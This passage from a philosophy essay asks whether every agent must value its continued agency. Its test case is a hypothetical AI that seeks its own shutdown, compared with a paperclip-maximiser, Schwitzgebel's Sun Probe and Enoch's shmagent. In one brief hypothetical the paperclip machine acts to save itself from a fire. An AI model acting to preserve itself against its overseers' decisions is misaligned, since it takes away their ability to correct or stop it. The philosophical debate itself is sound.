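Even for bees, the reply implies either that the bee doesn't act when it stings, because the colony is the agent and the bee is only a part of it, or that an agent needn't maintain itself so long as it helps to maintain something it belongs to. A shutdown-seeker could also help to maintain something it belongs to. For example, a company might run thousands of AI systems, each of which does one job and then wants to be shut down. Each shutdown would free hardware for the next system and so help to keep the company going, as the deaths of bees help to keep a colony going.

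Human self-sacrifice suggests a different reply. Barandiaran and Almendros think that people also maintain a psychological identity, built from habits, interests and plans. A prisoner who dies rather than betray her friends might preserve this identity. But then self-maintenance means staying true to oneself for as long as one exists, as it does for Korsgaard's practical identities, and an agent that never wavered in seeking its own shutdown would do this very well.

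### Organisation and reasons

The biological account offers constitutivists something they want, a standard that applies to a system because of what it is. But it is hard to get from that standard to a reason. Suppose a patient asks her doctors to turn off the pacemaker that keeps her alive. While she speaks, her body is regulating its temperature and repairing its tissues. Turning off the pacemaker would be bad by the standard of her body's self-maintaining organisation, but it doesn't follow that she has contradicted herself or has a reason to withdraw her request.

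Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, would resist this separation. He argues that we need the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons to understand purposive systems, from the simplest protocells to human beings. Reasons might then be a late and complicated form of the value that sugar has for a bacterium. But Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how theorists of this school define value and normativity. The phrase "good for the system" is certainly ambiguous, since it could mean that something keeps the system going or that the system has reason to seek it.

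Even if Barandiaran is right about where reasons come from, it doesn't follow that they must still favour survival. In the 2009 paper, he and his co-authors say that behaviour needn't answer only to the conditions of biological survival, and that they don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word "agent". The patient is an agent in their sense and in Smith's, and she wants her life to end.

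These accounts therefore address how a system holds together rather than what an agent has reason to value. They could explain why nearly everything that acts also tries to survive, but they don't show that a being which can ask whether to go on must answer yes. Using them to exclude the shutdown-seeker would also weaken constitutivism, which was supposed to find norms that nobody could escape by wanting the wrong things. If only systems that maintain themselves count as agents, a highly capable program could escape all of those norms, whatever it wanted, because other people maintained its hardware.

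## When it is fair to reply that the system is not an agent

In the 1950s Claude Shannon built a box with a single switch, based on an idea of Marvin Minsky's. When someone turned the switch on, the lid opened, a mechanical hand came out and turned the switch off, and the lid closed. All the box did was shut itself down, and it clearly wasn't an agent. But a box that rang a bell when someone turned it on wouldn't be an agent either, so shutting itself down isn't what kept Shannon's box from being one.

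It is fair to exclude Shannon's box because we would exclude the box with the bell for the same reason. Both have one fixed response and no beliefs, regardless of what the response achieves. We can apply the same test to a constitutivist who says that a shutdown-seeking system isn't an agent, by asking whether she would also exclude a system that differs from it in only one respect.

### The same machine with another goal

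Suppose a company builds two machines to the same design. Each has a model of the world, a planner that predicts the results of different actions, and a score that the planner tries to maximise. The first machine's score is the number of paperclips in existence, and the second's is 1 if that machine is permanently off and 0 otherwise. The company has both machines correct spreadsheets, and rewards the first with wire and the second with access to its shutdown button. They might do the same work in much the same way for weeks.

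A constitutivist could consistently say that neither machine is an agent, perhaps because neither maintains itself. But then the wish to be shut down is not a reason for denying that either is an agent. We can no longer use the case to test whether agents must value their agency, and the critic has to find another example.

She could instead say that only the paperclip machine is an agent. Since the machines differ only in their goals, she would be excluding the second one because of its goal. But the case was meant to settle whether an agent can have that goal.

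It is sometimes fair to reply that the system is not an agent. Katsafanas denies that someone who moves the pieces without the aim of chess is playing chess, and we accept this because we already know what chess is and because the aim explains what players do. Similarly, a constitutivist has to name something agents do that the second machine can't do because it doesn't want to last. Choosing means to an end, acting on one principle, and making sense of one's own actions don't qualify, because the second machine can do all three as well as the first can.

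If a fire broke out, the paperclip machine would try to save itself, but the shutdown-seeker wouldn't unless the fire might leave it damaged but running. Suppose, though, that the paperclip machine has used all the steel it can reach except its own frame, and feeds itself into the press to make a last few hundred paperclips. It is no longer protecting itself, and this act ends its agency. If it is still an agent when it does this, then failing to protect oneself can't be what disqualifies the shutdown-seeker. Denying that it is an agent makes it hard to see how a soldier who throws himself on a grenade could be one.

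We can assess the two machines using an account of agency that takes no side in this dispute. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. An agent can represent its surroundings, itself and its options. It has goals, estimates how well each option would serve them, and chooses accordingly. It can also plan and monitor itself, learn when things don't turn out as expected, and do all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both rank low on this profile, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents of a sort.

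The paperclip machine and the shutdown-seeker have the same profile across the seven capacities, because wanting to survive isn't one of them. Chai and Railton do say that the earliest agents must have been able to get what they needed to survive and reproduce. This would explain why evolved agents usually want to live, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that people built. They also point out that people set the goals of most current AI systems, whereas natural agents can revise their final goals. If a fixed goal makes the shutdown-seeker less of an agent, it also makes the paperclip machine less of an agent.

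### A mind with more in it

A constitutivist might reply that both machines are too simple to be agents, since each has a single goal and can't question it. The critic can answer by describing a system with a richer mind that still wants something that will destroy it.

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes Sun Probe, a spacecraft built by a factory in orbit that immediately begins a three-day dive into the Sun. It is conscious and intelligent because it has to revise its theories and adjust its sensors without waiting minutes for signals from Earth. Its designers gave it values that put the mission first. It knows this and is glad of it, and it regards the dive as a free expression of its deepest values.

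The probe in Schwitzgebel's short story *Passion of the Sun Probe* has plenty of interests besides diving into the Sun. In three days it writes 87 journal articles, and it holds twenty conversations at once. The law requires its makers to confirm that it consents to the dive and to give it enough fuel to reach an asteroid where it could live instead. It chooses the Sun even though it estimates that its total happiness would be 18.2 times greater on the asteroid.

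One could doubt how carefully the probe has thought about its choice. Its controllers complain that it first consented too quickly to have considered the matter, and when an older probe that chose the asteroid sends it a message, it deletes the message in disgust. But the two probes seem to be the same kind of machine, and they faced the same choice. If only the older one is an agent, being an agent depends on having decided to live. The critic needs only a possible agent, so it doesn't matter that the story is fiction.

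Another reason to doubt that the probe is an agent is where its values came from. Schwitzgebel and Garza address this with a second case, Second Probe, which has robot parents who bring it up lovingly and send it to school. It starts with ordinary childish values, slowly matures, and chooses a career as a solar scientist. By the time it dives into the Sun, it may be exactly like Sun Probe except for its memories. They think this difference in history matters because Second Probe could consider other ways of living and so is more responsible for its choice. But they say only that Sun Probe's freedom is impaired, not that it has none. A constitutivist who excludes Sun Probe because of its history would also need a different reason to exclude Second Probe.

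Neither probe is quite a shutdown-seeker, because both dive into the Sun to learn about it. Suppose Second Probe learns on the way that another craft has already sent back all the data Second Probe could collect. It reconsiders, talks to its parents, and finds that it still wants to end in the Sun, now for no further purpose. It steers as skilfully as before and can explain each course correction. If it was an agent before the news, it is hard to believe that it isn't one afterwards.

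The last comparison is with a woman who has a terminal illness and decides, after months of thought, to ask for an assisted death in a place where it is legal. After deciding, she still argues with her doctor and keeps her promise to ring her sister. Assisted dying laws generally require the patient to be capable of making the decision herself, which would make no sense if making it showed that she was no longer an agent. Her case shows that someone can resolve to end her agency while remaining an agent. It doesn't show that an agent can want its own end for its own sake, because she may want to die only to escape her illness.

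| Cases compared | What differs | What follows if only the second is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip machine and the shutdown-seeker | What the goal is | There are goals that no agent can have |
| The paperclip machine with steel to spare, and the same machine when only its frame is left | Whether the goal still gives it a reason to survive | No agent can knowingly destroy itself for a goal |
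| Second Probe and Sun Probe | How it came to have its values | An agent must have grown into its values |
| The older probe and Sun Probe | What it decided | An agent must decide to live |
| Second Probe before and after the news | Whether it wants its end for the sake of something else | An agent can seek its own end only as part of some further aim |
| The woman on Monday and on Friday | Whether she has resolved to die | Nobody can resolve to die and still be an agent |

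A constitutivist would probably do best to defend the claim about further aims, since it allows for the soldier, the woman and the original probes. But the constitutivist would have to explain why Second Probe should stop being an agent when it loses the further aim but keeps all its abilities. Without such an explanation, the claim looks more like a view about which goals are worth having than about what it takes to act.

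Schwitzgebel and Garza criticise some machines that are willing to die, but not for failing to be agents. They borrow from Douglas Adams a talking cow that wants diners to eat it. They argue that the cow lacks self-respect because it treats its own life as less important than somebody's dinner. A probe that died to measure the temperature of a can of soda would have a similar fault. They blame the designers, but they also say that the cow *should* see what it is worth, which would be odd to say of something that couldn't respond to reasons. A constitutivist could make the same complaint about a shutdown-seeker, but she would then be calling it a defective agent rather than denying that it is an agent.

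### Content to be something else

If a constitutivist still insists that a shutdown-seeker isn't an agent, David Enoch's 2006 objection to constitutivism suggests a reply. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say all agents have. In a speech that Ferrero quotes, the shmagent says, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and asks why it should be an agent. Enoch compares this with chess, where the rules determine the correct move but give me no reason to make it unless I have a reason to be playing. He argues that the aim of agency likewise gives me reasons only if I have a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivism can't supply that reason.

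A shutdown-seeker would lose very little by being a shmagent. It could go on correcting spreadsheets until the company let it reach the button, and the company would still have to predict its behavior and bargain with it. If so, the claim that every agent must value its continued agency might be true but matter much less than it seemed to.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, answers Enoch by distinguishing two questions. The first is whether an agent should remain one. People face this question when they consider taking a nap, having a general anaesthetic or drinking a third martini, and so does the soldier with the grenade. It is an ordinary question about what to do, and whatever norm governs agency will settle it. The second is whether something that isn't an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only a being that can act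 for reasons has reasons to act. We don't wake up for a reason, for example, since we can't act on reasons while asleep.

Ferrero reaches a similar conclusion from his point that anyone who questions agency is already using it. A shmagent that argues about whether to be an agent is therefore acting as one. Something with no agency at all might make the same sounds, but they would be no more of a challenge than a trained parrot's speech.

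These are good replies to Enoch, but they make it harder to say that a shutdown-seeker isn't an agent. Silverstein and Ferrero both deny that something could lack the essential features of agency and still be very like an agent. Silverstein says this would be like a game that was just like chess except that it had no pieces, no board and different rules. Ferrero thinks such a thing would resemble an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. But the shutdown-seeker behaves like the paperclip machine for weeks because they share a design. So if the paperclip machine is an agent, the shutdown-seeker very probably is too. Someone who denies this has to say that the shutdown-seeker's planning and bargaining are as empty as the parrot's speech, which might be believable of a simple program but not of Second Probe.

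These replies also don't show that an agent must want to remain one. Silverstein rejects the idea that agency is inescapable. He compares it to his office, which he can leave only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but which isn't a prison for that reason. He also argues that a norm keeps its authority even when it gives us reason to stop being subject to it. On his view, the norm binds us because we are agents now, whether or not being an agent is good. If all action aimed at pleasure, for instance, the norm of pleasure might sometimes give us reason to stop pursuing pleasure, because people who try too hard to enjoy themselves often fail.

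A system that uses its agency to end that agency therefore faces the first of Silverstein's questions, and the norm that governs agency could in principle favour ending it. So constitutivism doesn't imply that every agent must value its continued agency. The constitutivist can keep her account of where reasons come from and concede that they sometimes favour stopping. She could still argue that her particular norm never does, but she would have to argue from that norm and not from the fact that agents can't step outside agency.

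Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, argues that the usual reply to Enoch leaves out one case. The reply shows that agents would defeat themselves by becoming shmagents, but it doesn't cover shmagents that are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter. If the constitutivist were right that the shutdown-seeker is not an agent, it might never have been one, which would put it in this position. Silverstein would say that it then has no reason to do anything. If so, it also has no reason to stay on, and the constitutivist couldn't accuse it of ignoring one.

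There may be a better way to explain why the norms of agency bind us. *Constitutivism's Plight* compares four ways agency might be inescapable and finds that a version of just one, the idea that agency is our plight, appears to explain the force of norms. But as Silverstein points out, agency is our plight only while we are agents. Its norms could therefore bind a shutdown-seeker for as long as it runs without giving it a reason to keep running.

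### Accepting the case

A constitutivist can also agree that the shutdown-seeker is an agent with nothing wrong with it, as Sharon Street's Humean constructivism allows. Street thinks the nature of valuing determines what follows from a set of values, but not which values an agent must start with. For example, someone who values an end is committed to taking the means she knows to be necessary, because otherwise she wouldn't count as valuing it. Beyond such requirements, what an agent has reason to do depends on its own values.

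Street defends this view by considering people with very strange but consistent values, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One of them, an example taken from Derek Parfit, cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Most philosophers would say he has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays whether or not he cares about it. Street argues that he has no such reason if his values really are coherent and he hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

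The shutdown-seeker could be another coherent eccentric. Its values would give it reasons to work towards shutdown but none to want a longer life, and we could still criticise it if it acted badly by those values. Street takes valuing to involve more than wanting something, so the machine with a score to maximise might not count as valuing anything, though Second Probe almost certainly would.

Anyone who accepts Street's whole view must also accept that her perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, has no reason to stop unless his own values provide one. Many constitutivists took up their theory to avoid this conclusion. They could still accept the shutdown-seeker by holding that every agent has a reason not to torture others, but that no agent has to want to go on existing. They would need to derive the first claim without assuming that agents care about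 their own futures, which rules out some versions of Smith's argument but perhaps not every argument.

Both sides have so far assumed that there is a fact about whether the shutdown-seeker is an agent. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, questions this by comparing agency with art. Artists have to do something new, but they also need an audience that could recognise the result as art. Because of these two pressures, people never settle what art is. Walden calls art an essentially contested kind and thinks agency is another. People can take up ways of living that nobody has tried before, but only ways that others could recognise, so a person can decide to be a comics inker but not a mattress.

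If Walden is right, nobody can rule out an aim just by declaring it contrary to the nature of agency. People can resist a new way of living, as audiences resist new art, but they have to argue about it on its merits. New roles usually begin as variations on familiar ones, and a shutdown-seeker's life isn't so far from roles we already have. Someone who winds up a failed company works hard towards the day when her job will no longer exist. Unlike the shutdown-seeker, she carries on with her life afterwards, and people might reasonably disagree about how much that matters.

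Walden also thinks that critics can't refute a constitutivist by producing an uncontroversial agent that lacks the required aim, because whether something is an agent will always be open to dispute. His argument concerns beings that can choose and revise their own way of living, so it applies more to Second Probe than to a machine with one fixed goal. Whether such a machine is an agent would depend on some other account, such as Chai and Railton's.

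Even so, uncertainty about what counts as an agent is a bigger problem for the constitutivist than for her critic. She claims that *every* agent must value its continued agency, so a single agent that doesn't would prove her wrong. To establish her claim, she has to know where agency ends, and she can't if people can always reopen that question. The critic may be unable to refute the claim, but he doesn't need to if he only denies that anyone has shown it to be true.
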